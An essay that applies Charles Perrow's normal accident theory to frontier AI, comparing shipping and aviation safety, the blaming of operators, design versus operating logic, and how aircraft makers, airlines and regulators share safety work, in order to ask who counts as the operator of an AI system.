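# Manufacturers and Operators: Who Runs Frontier AI, and What It Means for Judging the Industry Accident-Prone

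## What is an error-inducing system, and who counts as its operator?

An error-inducing system is an industry whose organisation, incentives and regulation produce errors and defeat attempts to reduce them. The idea comes from Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who compared accidents in nuclear power, chemicals, aviation, shipping, mining, dams and space flight. His example was merchant shipping. The usual example of the opposite, an error-avoiding system, is commercial aviation, where the way the industry works helps people find and remove errors.

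Perrow based his judgement of shipping mostly on captains and the companies that employ them, who run the ships from day to day. Anyone judging frontier AI (the most capable AI models and the industry around them) in the same way first has to say who runs it. One company trains a model, another may build it into a product, and a customer may type the instructions, though sometimes a single company does nearly all of this. These roles are less clearly divided than those of shipyard and shipowner.

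### Complex interactions and tight coupling

Perrow developed normal accident theory after much of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the theory, some systems will sometimes fail in ways that nobody can foresee or stop in time, because they combine complex interactions with tight coupling.

In a linear system, such as an assembly line, the parts affect one another in the planned order, and a worker can see what a stoppage will do. Interactions are complex when parts that aren't adjacent in the plan affect each other anyway, because they happen to stand side by side or share a pump, or because the staff have to guess what is happening from indirect readings. The difference is a matter of degree, and Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a course summary of the 1984 edition of Perrow's book, describes vulnerable systems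 as having perhaps 90% linear interactions instead of 99%.

A system is tightly coupled when its processes cannot wait, its steps must follow a fixed order, and it has little to spare in materials or staff. Any buffer or substitute must be designed in, because nobody will have time to improvise one. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, since somebody else can teach if a lecturer falls ill. A dam is tightly coupled with linear interactions, so the people in charge may understand exactly how it is failing and still be unable to stop it.

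Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, illustrates complex interactions with the Dauntless Colocotronis, a tanker that grazed a sunken wreck while going up the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts put the wreck in the wrong place, and the depth they gave dated from a time of high water. The scrape was slight, but it opened the hull just where an oil tank met the pump room, and oil seeped through. The heat of the pump room thinned the oil, so it flowed faster, reached a seal around a shaft near the floor, and leaked along the shaft into the engine room. There it evaporated into an explosive gas, and a spark set it off. The crew fought the fire with water hoses, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire party opened a door and met a series of explosions. Three nearly empty gas cylinders stored just inside the door had burst in the heat, but the party believed that the oil was still giving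 off gas, and retreated.

No one had planned a link between the oil tank and the engine room, and the crew had no way of knowing that one now existed. Perrow calls such an accident "normal", even if it is rare, because it follows from what the system is like and more care would not have removed the possibility.

Perrow sorts the things that can fail into six components: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. The tanker accident involved most of them. The low river and the wreck belong to the environment, and the bad charts belong to supplies or perhaps to procedures. A crew member had tied open a fire door, which falls under operators. The position of the pump room and the shaft that ran from it into the engine room are matters of design. Perrow's system therefore includes the maker of a technology, even if the maker's work ended years before the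 accident.

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, Perrow observes that operators are generally the first to be blamed. This suits everyone else, because the remedy is then a better operator rather than a change to the system. At Three Mile Island, the staff made matters worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water, but they were following their training.

### From a technology to an industry

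System accidents, in which several failures interact in ways nobody anticipated, are rare even by Perrow's own estimate. According to the Ohio University summary, American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow thought about a tenth of these described accidents, and that 5 to 10% of those were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 a year, or at most one report in a hundred. He also conceded that the famous disasters that followed the first edition of his book (the Bhopal gas leak, the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill) do not fit the theory. In each of them, designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes.

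A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can keep dangerous systems safe. Perrow sides with the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and found high reliability theory inadequate. That dispute is mainly about whether the worst systems can ever be safe enough. It leaves open why preventable accidents keep happening where everybody knows the danger. Perrow's explanation is organisational. Firms press for output, accident investigators have interests of their own, and companies pass their losses on to the public.

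Perrow judges whole industries separately from technologies, and the two judgements can conflict. He calls shipping error-inducing, although flying would be the greater worry if judged only by his chart of interactions against coupling. On that chart, he places aircraft in the dangerous corner with nuclear plants, and marine transport on the linear side with dams and railways.

### What is wrong with shipping

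The National Academies chapter *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting* lists Perrow's reasons for calling marine transport an error-inducing system: economic pressure on the captain, an authoritarian order on board that hides how much the work depends on everyone, the structure of the industry and of marine insurance, and the difficulty of national and international regulation. Hetherington (2006), a review of research on safety at sea, takes nearly the same list from the 1999 edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*.

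The economic pressure is clearest in the 1967 wreck of the Torrey Canyon. An experienced and, by Perrow's account, meticulous captain was taking a large tanker to British Petroleum's deep-water terminal in Wales. The company's agent had told him that if he missed high water at Milford Haven, he would have to wait five days for the next suitable tide. He also wanted to arrive four hours early, because the ship drew 52 feet 4 inches at its deepest point, which was too much for the harbour. The crew would need that time in calm water to pump oil from the middle tanks to the ends, which would reduce the draft by two inches.

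To save about six hours, the captain went through the Scilly Islands instead of around them. The passage is easy in good weather for a navigator who checks the ship's position often. He took it at full speed. Fishing boats kept him from making his last turn when he wanted to, and six minutes later a new bearing showed that he had overshot the channel. He ordered the wheel hard to the left. The helmsman turned it, but nothing happened because the captain had left the steering on automatic. He threw the switch and helped turn the wheel, but it was too late. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil along the coasts of the English Channel.

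Perrow does not claim to know why the captain did everything he did, and he doubts that the captain's own explanations would settle it. He argues only that production pressure contributed to the choice of a route that left less slack and brought hazards closer together, which made the voyage more complex and tightly coupled. A ship built with plenty of room for error can lose it when it has to keep to a timetable, so a technology's coupling depends on how it is operated as well as how it is built.

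Perrow barely mentions the manufacturer in this account. His examples of the "if only" statements people make after an accident cover the captain's route, his speed, the fishing boats and the forgotten switch. The steering gear comes up only as something the captain forgot. One could equally ask whoever designed the bridge why a helmsman could turn a wheel that had no effect and get no warning.

The authoritarian order on board is harder to show from a single wreck, though one man on the Torrey Canyon chose the route, the speed and the steering mode, and nobody caught his lapse in time. According to the National Academies, the captain by tradition has the last word and is always right, but nobody on the bridge has all the information. The officer of the watch has most of what the charts and radio provide, the pilot (a local expert who boards near port) knows the harbour, and the helmsman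 watches the rudder. A simple order to change engine speed may pass through the pilot, the captain and a mate before it reaches an engineer, and each of them can mishear it. Crews readily pass orders down this chain but do not raise doubts with their superiors unless the company has worked to encourage them. The National Academies call this a possible deficiency and admit that they examined no empirical research on it, so it is better to treat it as an informed diagnosis than as a finding.

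A merchant ship may have an owner in one country, a flag from another and a cargo that belongs to a third party. The Torrey Canyon flew the Liberian flag and was on charter to British Petroleum. Shaw, in *What's Behind Human Error?*, writes from inside the tanker business about how this affects a crew. An owner may announce that safety comes first and then pay a bonus for time in service. A contract may reward arrival at midnight, so the crew stay up late to anchor and get up early to berth. Seafarers infer from these incentives what the company really wants. Investigators focus on the official statements about safety and may not see the bonus scheme as relevant.

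Insurers, by contrast, ought to demand safe ships, since they pay for wrecks. Perrow's most detailed account of how this incentive can fail is about industrial property insurance, and it applies to ships only by analogy. A large reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by avoiding claims. It hired more traders, employed fewer property inspectors, and encouraged the remaining inspectors to sign up risky properties for the premiums. Fires and explosions increased, but the currency profits more than covered the claims. In shipping, liability rules add another problem. An owner can normally limit what it has to pay, but according to Shaw it may lose that protection if its own systems were at fault. It is therefore convenient for everyone ashore if the crew is at fault.

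The last item on the list is weak regulation. A ship sails under the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose the flag. International conventions, regional rules and port inspections also apply, according to OSHwiki, a reference site on workplace safety. The problem lies more in who has the power and the will to enforce these rules than in a shortage of them. In the 1999 edition, Perrow reports with dismay the work of his student Leo Tasca, who compared the US Coast Guard's and National Transportation Safety Board's findings on four collisions with the evidence in court. In all four cases, the investigators had neglected or left out the factors that would have made the shipowners liable, and the owners lost in court. Four cases are few, and Tasca could use only collisions that led to lawsuits. But Perrow had relied on such reports himself, and one of the four collisions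 was in his book.

Perrow published his judgement on shipping in 1984, and the industry has changed since. The International Safety Management Code of the 1990s confirmed that the company managing a ship has ultimate responsibility for its safety, and required the company to provide the means. Tanker accidents and spills fell between 1990 and the early 2000s. A companion paper, also called *What's Behind Human Error?*, reports that the number of incidents rose again after 2003, in a growing fleet, and gives much of the credit for the drop in pollution to the double hull. This change in how shipyards build tankers doesn't stop a tired officer from hitting a rock, but it reduces the pollution that results. An industry can therefore keep inducing errors while its manufacturers reduce the damage those errors do.

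### The contrast with aviation

Perrow's comparison with aviation depends on who has an interest in finding out the truth. Since 1975 American pilots and controllers have been able to report incidents and near misses to a body outside the regulator, with immunity in all but extreme cases. They filed more than 4,000 reports a year, and Perrow was struck by how freely they blamed themselves. He wrote that a similar, almost anonymous system would be "extremely beneficial" for nuclear power and marine transport. He suspects that the bias in reports on ship collisions arises because shipping lacks strong and varied interests that could push back, given its weak unions, scattered customers and a weakened Coast Guard. He suspects this would be less true of aircraft investigators.

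He says only that he "suspects" this, and he did not think aviation was free of the pressures he found at sea. By 1999 he had accepted that air traffic controllers judged themselves mainly by how many aircraft they could fit into the landing slots, and treated safety more as a limit on the work than as its purpose. He also cites figures that make it hard to treat aviation as a single industry. Africa's accident rate was 26 times that of the United States, and in 1996 16% of the world's airlines had 70% of the accidents. Airlines around the world buy from much the same manufacturers, so a good deal of the difference must come from how airlines, airports and governments run the aircraft after delivery, though the age of the fleets will account for some of it. This is perhaps the best reason for judging an industry by its operators.

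### Who gets hurt

Perrow divides the victims of accidents into four classes, according to how much say they had. First-party victims are the operators, who, according to the Ohio University summary, include other workers on the site as well as those at the controls. Second-party victims take part in the system without controlling it, such as a ship's passengers or a driver who delivers to a chemical plant. Third-party victims are bystanders. Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, who may be exposed to toxic chemicals or radiation and get nothing from the activity. Perrow cares most about the bystanders and the unborn, because they never agreed to the risk and no one pays them for it.

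Which class a victim belongs to depends on who the operator is. A pilot goes down with the aircraft, so the person best placed to prevent a crash also has the strongest motive to do so. Suppose a company uses an AI system to sort job applications, and the system wrongly rejects someone. If the company is the operator, the applicant is a bystander and the operator is not among the victims. A person who asks an AI system to tidy up some files, and loses them, is harder to classify. Giving the instruction suggests that the person is an operator, but they may have had no more control over what followed than a passenger has over a ship.

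### The roles in AI, and four meanings of "operator"

A developer is a company that trains an AI model, and a frontier developer trains the most capable ones. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own business or product, such as a bank that uses one to answer customers' questions. The user is the person who gives the system its instructions in a particular case. The system is often an agent, which means that it acts on someone's behalf over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. The user of an agent may give one instruction in the morning and see the result in the afternoon.

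How much control the developer keeps over a model depends greatly on how the deployer gets access to it. Most frontier developers sell access through an API, which lets the deployer's software send requests to a model running on computers the developer controls. The developer can then watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a customer at any time. A shipyard has nothing like this power over a ship at sea. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer cannot recall those copies, so releasing open weights is much more like selling a ship.

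A developer may also deploy its own models, with no second company between it and the user. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service itself, and Anthropic does the same with Claude.

Writers on this subject use the word "operator" in at least four ways, which limits its usefulness.

| Whose usage | Who is the operator | Is the maker included? |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | The people at the controls, including pilots and ships' officers | No |
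| Aviation | The airline, or whoever else runs the flights | No, unless it runs flights itself |
| EU AI Act | Providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives | Yes |
| Anthropic | A business or person that builds on its models, usually through the API | Not in its role as developer |

In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow puts operators at the lowest level of the organisation, including pilots and ships' officers. In aviation, these people are called the crew, and the operator is the airline that employs them. The distinction is also useful for shipping, because much of what Perrow criticises in the industry comes from owners putting pressure on captains.

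The other two meanings nearly contradict each other. In the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, "operator" covers almost everyone in the supply chain, including the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. It excludes people who use AI for private purposes. Anthropic uses "operator" for its business customers, as distinct from itself and from users. So when a bank builds an assistant on Claude, Anthropic is an operator under the Act, as a provider, but not in its own vocabulary. The bank is an operator in both senses. The bank's customer who types a question is an operator in neither, but may fit Perrow's sense best, as the person nearest the controls.

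All four usages share the idea that the operator is the person or organisation that runs a technology while it is working. A ship's operators are its owner and captain, and Perrow judged shipping by their conduct and hardly at all by that of the shipyards. When an AI model runs on its developer's computers, inside another company's product, on a user's instructions, the operator could be the developer, the company or the user, so it is unclear whose conduct we should judge AI by.

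## What did Perrow say about designers and manufacturers?

Perrow writes about the failures of manufacturers as well as those of crews and their employers, though his account of shipping leaves out the shipyards almost entirely. In *Normal Accidents*, he lists the faults that NASA found in the Mercury programme, which put the first Americans in space. Half the spare parts were defective, some capsules had more than 500 defects, and some batteries had holes in them. He also criticises General Motors for rejecting its engineers' warning that the Corvair car would flip over without a $15 stabilising bar.

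Perrow wrote most fully about designers in *Organizational Context of Human Factors* (1982), a paper for the US Navy's research office that was published in a journal in 1983 as "The Organizational Context of Human Factors Engineering". He asks why engineers keep producing equipment that is hard to run when a discipline exists to prevent it. That discipline, human factors engineering or ergonomics, is the study of how to fit machines to the people who use them. Perrow put the number of practitioners in the United States at well under 10,000. They knew how to lay out a control panel, but designers often ignored them.

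Perrow says of the central part of his argument that "most of this is conjecture", and that he knows of no systematic evidence or even good case studies. He chose to concentrate on systems whose designers seemed to have neglected the operator, and does not claim that every organisation is like that. The paper is a theory with illustrations, some of them stories that engineers and naval staff told him.

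### Who pays for a poor design?

Perrow's theory starts with what top management rewards. He gives little weight to the idea that engineers are ignorant of operators' needs or contemptuous of them. He thinks it takes comparatively little effort to give two identical, adjacent subsystems the same control panel, or to put a safety device where people can easily reach it, and that engineers would make that effort if their superiors rewarded it. Since they often don't, he infers that management rewards something else.

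Management can do so with little consequence to itself because the operators are the ones who have to make the equipment work every day. The engineer will probably never learn how the design turned out. Senior managers hear little about it, perhaps after they have awarded the next contract. Operators do complain, but everyone else thinks their complaints are self-serving. A sailor who says that two valves are easy to confuse, for example, may seem to be making excuses for having opened the wrong one.

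Sometimes the whole industry knows about a bad design, as it did with the control rooms of nuclear plants, and still little changes. The Navy rotates its officers every two or three years, so those who order equipment have moved to other posts by the time it is delivered years later. An electricity company building a nuclear plant may have no technical experts of its own. Speed and power are also easier to sell than easy maintenance. When a fighter aircraft is too complicated to keep in service, the ground crew get the blame for the planes that cannot fly, and nobody is held accountable for the cost overruns.

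Perrow is less concerned with manufacturers than with "the consumer of these designs", on whom he places the ultimate responsibility. This is the organisation that draws up the specifications or does the design work itself. For a warship, it is the Navy, which also employs the crew. In aviation terms the Navy is the operator, so even in Perrow's theory of bad design, the ultimate responsibility lies with the organisation that runs the equipment.

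The argument depends on the buyer's power to specify what it buys. A bank that builds an assistant on a frontier model has little of that power, because it chooses among models that developers have already trained. If Perrow is right about the Navy, the equivalent responsibility in frontier AI lies mostly with the developer's management.

### Design logic and operating logic

Perrow gives the name design logic to what designers value in equipment, and operating logic to what the people who must run it need. He sets them side by side, and these are the main pairs:

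| Design logic | Operating logic |
|---|---|
| Clean design | Easy maintenance |
| New designs and equipment | Proven designs and equipment |
| Compactness | Easy access to information and controls |
| Scope for subcontracting | Subsystems that are compatible |
| Off-the-shelf gauges and controls | Legible, distinctive gauges and controls |
| A single dedicated source for each piece of information | Several ways to get and check information |
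| Information about each subsystem | Information about the whole system |

Designers also want low capital costs, which he notes is hard to square with their taste for the latest equipment.

A compact machine is elegant, but the design may put a valve behind a hot pipe. Off-the-shelf gauges save money, but they all look the same. During one Moon flight, ground controllers gave potentially disastrous wrong readings three times because three identical clocks stood close together. A single dedicated instrument is simple to build, but an operator who suspects it is wrong has nothing to check it against.

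The last pair matters most for normal accident theory. An engineer responsible for one subsystem can easily provide a display of its status. A display of the whole plant requires integrating that work with other engineers' work, which costs more. Operators who see only the status of each subsystem must guess the state of the plant, which Perrow says is one of the conditions that make interactions complex. Some of the complexity that confuses a crew therefore comes from decisions about what to show them.

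People who build products on AI models will recognise the second pair. Developers keep replacing their models with better ones, but a business that has thoroughly tested its product on an old model may prefer to keep using that model.

Perrow's main point is that engineering requirements never settle a design completely, and that the designer's choices also shape how people work. If operators do little except watch automatic equipment, they lose the skills they need in an emergency, their attention wanders, and they trust the machine too much. He suggests having a person run the system instead, while a computer monitors it and gives warnings. In shipping, his example, increasingly sophisticated navigation aids had not reduced accidents. Americans responded with more automation, while Europeans began to design equipment for a bridge crew instead of a single officer and to train junior officers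 to question their seniors. Manufacturers therefore had some influence over the authoritarian structure of the bridge, which he blamed for accidents at sea, and could make it better or worse.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy (backup parts and safety devices), and is too pessimistic as a result. That is a fair complaint about his best-known argument, but less so about the 1982 paper, where he also recommends steps that operators can delay or undo, more than one way to reach the same goal, and buffers that stop one subsystem's failure from disturbing the others. All of these loosen coupling, and it is mainly the maker who can provide them.

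### "Operator error" and forced errors

When something goes wrong with a badly designed machine, people usually blame operator error. Perrow thinks this is often a residual or political category. It is residual when investigators find that no equipment failed and conclude that the operator must have been at fault. It is political when an organisation is committed to the belief that sophisticated designs are safer than simple ones, and has to blame the operator because blaming the design would contradict that belief.

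Perrow prefers to ask whether an error was forced. In tennis, a player makes a forced error when the opponent's shot leaves no good return. An operator makes one when the equipment's design made the mistake likely. This idea predates Perrow's work and is better supported than most of his paper. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, investigators in 1947 concluded that pilot error had caused a number of military air crashes. Fitts and Jones then studied pilots in the cockpit and showed that features of the instruments and controls systematically led them to misread a situation or do something they did not intend.

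In a draft called *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2008) describes an American soldier in Afghanistan who entered the coordinates of a distant target into a handheld device to call in an air strike. When the device showed a low-battery warning, he changed the battery and then sent the request. He did not know that changing the battery reset the coordinates to his own position, and the strike killed him and most of his platoon. Perrow treats this as a failure of specification, because the programmers had presumably never imagined that sequence of events. The soldier's mistake also fits Perrow's definition of a forced error.

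Perrow does not excuse every operator. The same draft describes what he considers a rare case of simple operator error, in which the pilot of a Korean airliner steered by a compass setting instead of the inertial guidance system, drifted into Soviet airspace and was shot down. Such cases are hard to tell from the others, and the people who decide often have a stake in the answer.

Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes that interest. Owners and managers prefer to call an accident unique, because nobody is liable for a freak event. If they can't, they call it discrete, meaning that one thing went wrong and somebody can fix it. Two months after the accident, Babcock and Wilcox, which had built the reactor, said at a press conference that a valve had failed and that the real cause was that the operators had not followed the correct procedures. Perrow replies that several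 pieces of equipment had failed, that the design had a major error, and that the company's own experts at the site had found the event mysterious. An AI developer can make a similar defence by pointing to a user's careless instruction.

Like manufacturers, safety inspectors, accident investigators and congressional inquiries also seem to favour operator error as the explanation for accidents, according to Perrow. He finds this ironic, since people are harder to change than machines. But blaming operators lets everyone avoid a worse thought, that nobody should build a dangerous system if engineers cannot make it safe. The Ohio University *Book Review* draws a practical rule from his work: if investigators blame operators for most accidents in some type of system, the operators may be facing an impossible task.

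### The Navy's boilers and Boeing's cockpit

Perrow illustrates the theory with two organisations that treated human factors very differently. The US Navy had fitted about 100 ships with a new steam propulsion system, which doubled the pressure from about 600 to 1,200 pounds per square inch. In five years the ships had 37 serious boiler explosions, with a few serious injuries and no deaths. A leak at that pressure is almost impossible to see and can kill a sailor who walks past it. Perrow heard that the crew searched for leaks with a long rag tied to a stick, and knew they had found one when the steam cut the rag.

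Six people ran the plant, which extended through four decks and had hundreds of gauges and even more valves. Together they had to master 67 sets of procedures. Lighting the boiler was the most critical step, and it required people at several stations on different decks to coordinate closely over loudspeakers. They worked next to heavy machinery and wore ear protection, so one crew member served as a messenger. Some valves had the wrong labels, the diagrams did not match the equipment, and reaching certain gauges took a ladder and a flashlight. On one aircraft carrier, the entire boiler crew changed within 15 months. Under these conditions, almost anything that went wrong could pass for operator error.

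Human factors specialists had played no part in the design. After bad publicity and a harsh independent report, an admiral agreed to "recommend" that designers consider consulting them on the next fleet. When Perrow asked, he was told the Navy could assign eight specialists to this work, which would influence several billion dollars of spending.

An earlier U.S. Naval Institute article confirms that the 1,200-pound plants were troublesome. It attributes a high percentage of the Navy's engineering breakdown reports to them and mentions loss of life. It also says that two thirds of the Navy's 200 active escort ships and seven of its 13 attack carriers had these plants. That is about 140 ships, more than Perrow's figure. Neither source compares the explosions with the record of the older, lower-pressure plants, so readers cannot tell how many explosions were due to the layout and how many to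 the pressure itself.

Boeing, by contrast, had a sizeable team of human factors specialists working with the engineers on the cockpits of its 757 and 767 airliners from the start. They read pilots' incident reports, consulted pilots from Boeing and United Airlines, and tried to make sure that different engineers' parts of the cockpit fitted together. Even they found this hard, and nearly ordered two different colour systems for the screens in two parts of their own group.

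Even so, a navigation radio for the 767 arrived in nearly final form with knobs that were very hard to turn. The specialist told the designers this and pointed out that other knobs in the cockpit were easier, but did not persuade them. Tests then showed that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn the knobs, and the designers rejected those results too. They gave way only after the specialist measured the force needed on the 747, 737 and 727 and formally presented the figures. By then Boeing had ordered the radios, and people there estimated that the problem cost about half a million dollars.

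So Boeing's engineers could be as stubborn as the Navy's, but Boeing gave somebody the time and standing to keep arguing with them. Perrow explains the difference by noting that airlines can choose between aircraft, passengers can choose between airlines, and independent investigators and courts look into crashes. McDonnell Douglas suffered for the badly designed cargo door of its DC-10, whereas sailors can't switch to another navy. His evidence for Boeing's success is what the people he talked to told him. The 767 had only just entered service when he wrote, so it had almost no safety record, and he compares how the two organisations worked rather than how many accidents they had.

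### Goods sold to the masses

Perrow exempts products sold directly to large numbers of customers, such as personal computers, cameras and television sets, from his rule that operators suffer for poor design. He doesn't spell out the reason, but the buyer of a camera is usually its user, and a maker of awkward cameras will lose sales. For other equipment, he suggests that top management include a short questionnaire for operators to return anonymously, and tell the designers and vendors about it. He had seen this done only with mass consumer goods.

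The exception was never very strong. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow calls the market a "rudimentary, though imperfect" way of dealing with risks that people have some control over, and adds that consumers will not always pay for a safer product. He later changed his mind about the first example on his list. The finished version of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2011) calls personal computer software a market failure. Early customers wanted features, and few ran anything critical on a PC. By the time reliability and security mattered, Microsoft dominated the market, each new version had to work with the old ones, and rivals with safer products could not attract enough users.

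Perrow thought the large business systems supplied by IBM and SAP were very secure and reliable, because the suppliers worked closely with their customers and the systems were in constant use. He had written nearly the opposite in 1982, when he expected a mass market to press makers to build good products and large specialised contracts to shield them from that pressure. He concedes that he cannot prove that faulty software, much of it Microsoft's, was behind the security problem, and notes that Microsoft had improved. Still, his change of view suggests that a mass market protects users only if they can recognise a bad product before it harms them and can switch to another.

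Even that does not help people who are not customers. Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* describes how a 2024 problem at CrowdStrike, a mid-sized technology company, disabled more than 8.5 million Windows computers and led airlines to cancel nearly 7,000 flights. The stranded passengers had not chosen CrowdStrike's software, and most had probably never heard of the company.

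A chatbot that people subscribe to for themselves fits the exception fairly well. The buyer is the user and can move to a competitor more easily than a business could once leave Windows. The developer runs the model on its own computers, so it can learn far more about how people use the model than a camera maker could learn from any questionnaire. But users may not notice a wrong answer that reads well, and may choose a model for what it can do, much as early PC buyers chose features. The exception fits business products less well, because a customer who talks to a bank's assistant did not choose the model, and neither did a job applicant rejected by an employer's system.

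### Operators with status and a union

The other exception is industries where people listen to the operators. Perrow names the airlines and the space programme, where operators had a real say in design and were less readily blamed for accidents. In nuclear and chemical plants and among enlisted sailors, the operators had low pay, little formal training and low status. He attributes the difference to visibility, access to the courts, old stereotypes and unions. The Air Line Pilots Association had enough money to investigate every accident attributed to pilot error. He also cites the Air New Zealand crash on Mount Erebus in Antarctica. A royal commission reversed the official finding against the pilots and blamed the airline, but not the aircraft's manufacturer.

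Having an independent party to contradict the official account may protect operators from blame more than high status does. In September 1991, a power failure at an AT&T telephone centre cut New York's air traffic controllers off from their pilots, and more than 400 flights were cancelled. Perrow writes that executives said technicians had failed to inspect the equipment and had missed the alarms. The union then revealed that the three technicians responsible had been away all day at a class about a new alarm system, that many of the alarms did not work, and that management had ordered some of them disabled. These were ordinary technicians, and Perrow concludes that it takes at least one independent party to get past the charge of operator error.

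Some AI users do have status. Programmers are among the heaviest users, they complain in public, and many of them work for the developers, so the people who design the models also have to use them. Perrow similarly proposed that designers should have to operate their own equipment for a while. A call-centre employee who has to use whatever assistant the company has bought is in a position closer to that of the sailor in the boiler room.

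Neither has an equivalent of the pilots' association, with the money and expertise to investigate when someone blames a user. They would also find it harder to do what AT&T's union did, because its members worked in the building and knew which alarms weren't working, whereas much of the evidence about an AI failure is in records that the developer or deployer holds.

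## How do aircraft makers and airlines divide the work of safety?

Before an American airliner can carry paying passengers, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has to approve its design, the factory that builds it, the finished aircraft and the airline that will fly it. The maker is responsible for the design and the factory, and the airline for nearly everything after delivery, including maintenance, crews and the decision to let a flight leave. They keep exchanging manuals, fault reports and repair instructions for as long as the aircraft flies. Aviation's good safety record could be due to the makers, the airlines or this exchange.

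### From the drawing board to the gate

The maker first needs a type certificate, which approves the aircraft's design. Under the statute quoted in the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the agency issues one when it finds that the aircraft "is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the minimum standards. The maker runs most of the tests and does the calculations, and the FAA authorises some of the maker's employees to approve parts of the work on its behalf. To get a production certificate, the maker must then show that its factory can consistently build aircraft that match the approved design. Each finished aircraft also receives its own airworthiness certificate.

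Airlines base much of their daily work on documents the aircraft maker wrote. These include the flight manual, which gives the aircraft's limits and emergency procedures, and the instructions for inspecting and repairing it. The maker also proposes how much training pilots need before they fly a new type of aircraft. An FAA board evaluates the proposal and sets a minimum, which an airline may exceed. The FAA also approves a master list of equipment that may be out of order at take-off. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master list but not more lenient.

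To get the operating certificate it needs, an airline must satisfy the FAA that it has the managers, procedures, training and maintenance to run flights safely. It remains primarily responsible for the condition of its aircraft even if it pays another company to repair them. On a domestic flight, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for planning and releasing the flight. Once it is under way, the captain makes the final decisions. *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) quotes the federal rule that makes the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. The captain of the Torrey Canyon had much the same authority at sea, but he chose his route alone.

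The division is hardest to apply in maintenance, because the airline inspects the aircraft on a schedule based on the maker's beliefs about how the structure will fail. In 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant fell to her death. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010), a sociologist's study of the accident, explains that Boeing had divided the skin into ten-inch panels edged with straps to stop cracks from spreading. Boeing expected a rupture to open one panel like a flap, let the air out and leave the rest of the aircraft intact. But salt water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of metal, fatigue cracks had formed, and the straps did not hold.

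The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, pointed to the airline's "deficient" maintenance programme. Aloha protested that the aircraft complied with all the FAA's orders. Downer thinks the failure of Boeing's fail-safe design was arguably the more significant cause, and notes that the report led to few, if any, sanctions on the airline.

### What the airlines send back

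The law requires airlines to report certain failures to the FAA, such as fires and in-flight engine shutdowns, and makers to report product defects that lead to such failures. Everyday reporting is part of the commercial relationship between airline and maker. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), airlines tell the maker's field representatives about delays, cancellations, diversions and maintenance problems. The maker corrects the design of the aircraft it is still building and sends out service bulletins so that airlines can modify those already flying.

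A service bulletin is normally advice, and an airline may decide that the change is not worth the cost. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legal order often based on a maker's bulletin. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying. Whoever operates the aircraft is responsible for complying, even when the maker was at fault.

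*A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes turning one operator's failure into mandatory changes for everyone else. Directives are the clearest case of this, but how well they work depends on how well the FAA judges the problem. Before the Aloha accident, Boeing had issued a bulletin about the 737's fuselage joints, but the FAA had made only some of the proposed inspections mandatory. The NTSB listed that decision among the contributing causes.

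Airlines also look for trouble in flights that ended normally. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, Higgins describes how safety staff analyse the data that aircraft record on every flight. They can see, for example, that approaches to a runway are becoming too fast or badly aligned before anyone has an accident there. In 1997 industry, labour and government organisations formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which decided early on that airlines would share safety data and not compete on safety.

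In October 2026, the FAA finalised an order that generally exempts voluntarily shared safety material from freedom of information requests, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). The order covers safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records that companies volunteer to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership that includes the 1997 group. It does not protect information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. The FAA argued that participants might hold back sensitive information without the exemption. That is plausible, but the order leaves passengers and researchers dependent on whatever summaries the FAA chooses to release.

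### Why pilots report to NASA

The people who know most about a crew's mistake have a reason to keep quiet about it. Aviation addresses this problem with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of a crash that another airline could have warned about. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood a clearance on the way into Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. They told their company, which cautioned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

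NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that argues for confidential reporting, blames the lack of a way to pass such a warning to other airlines. According to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, however, United had told the regulator, the FAA, that the wording of clearances confused some of its crews, and the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

The FAA first opened its own reporting programme in May 1975. According to AOPA, it received no reports in six months. The FAA could punish the pilots it was asking to report their own mistakes, and the pilots' union told the agency that it could not be the one to receive the reports. NASA, a research agency with no power to punish anyone, began receiving them on 15 April 1976. The FAA still funds the system.

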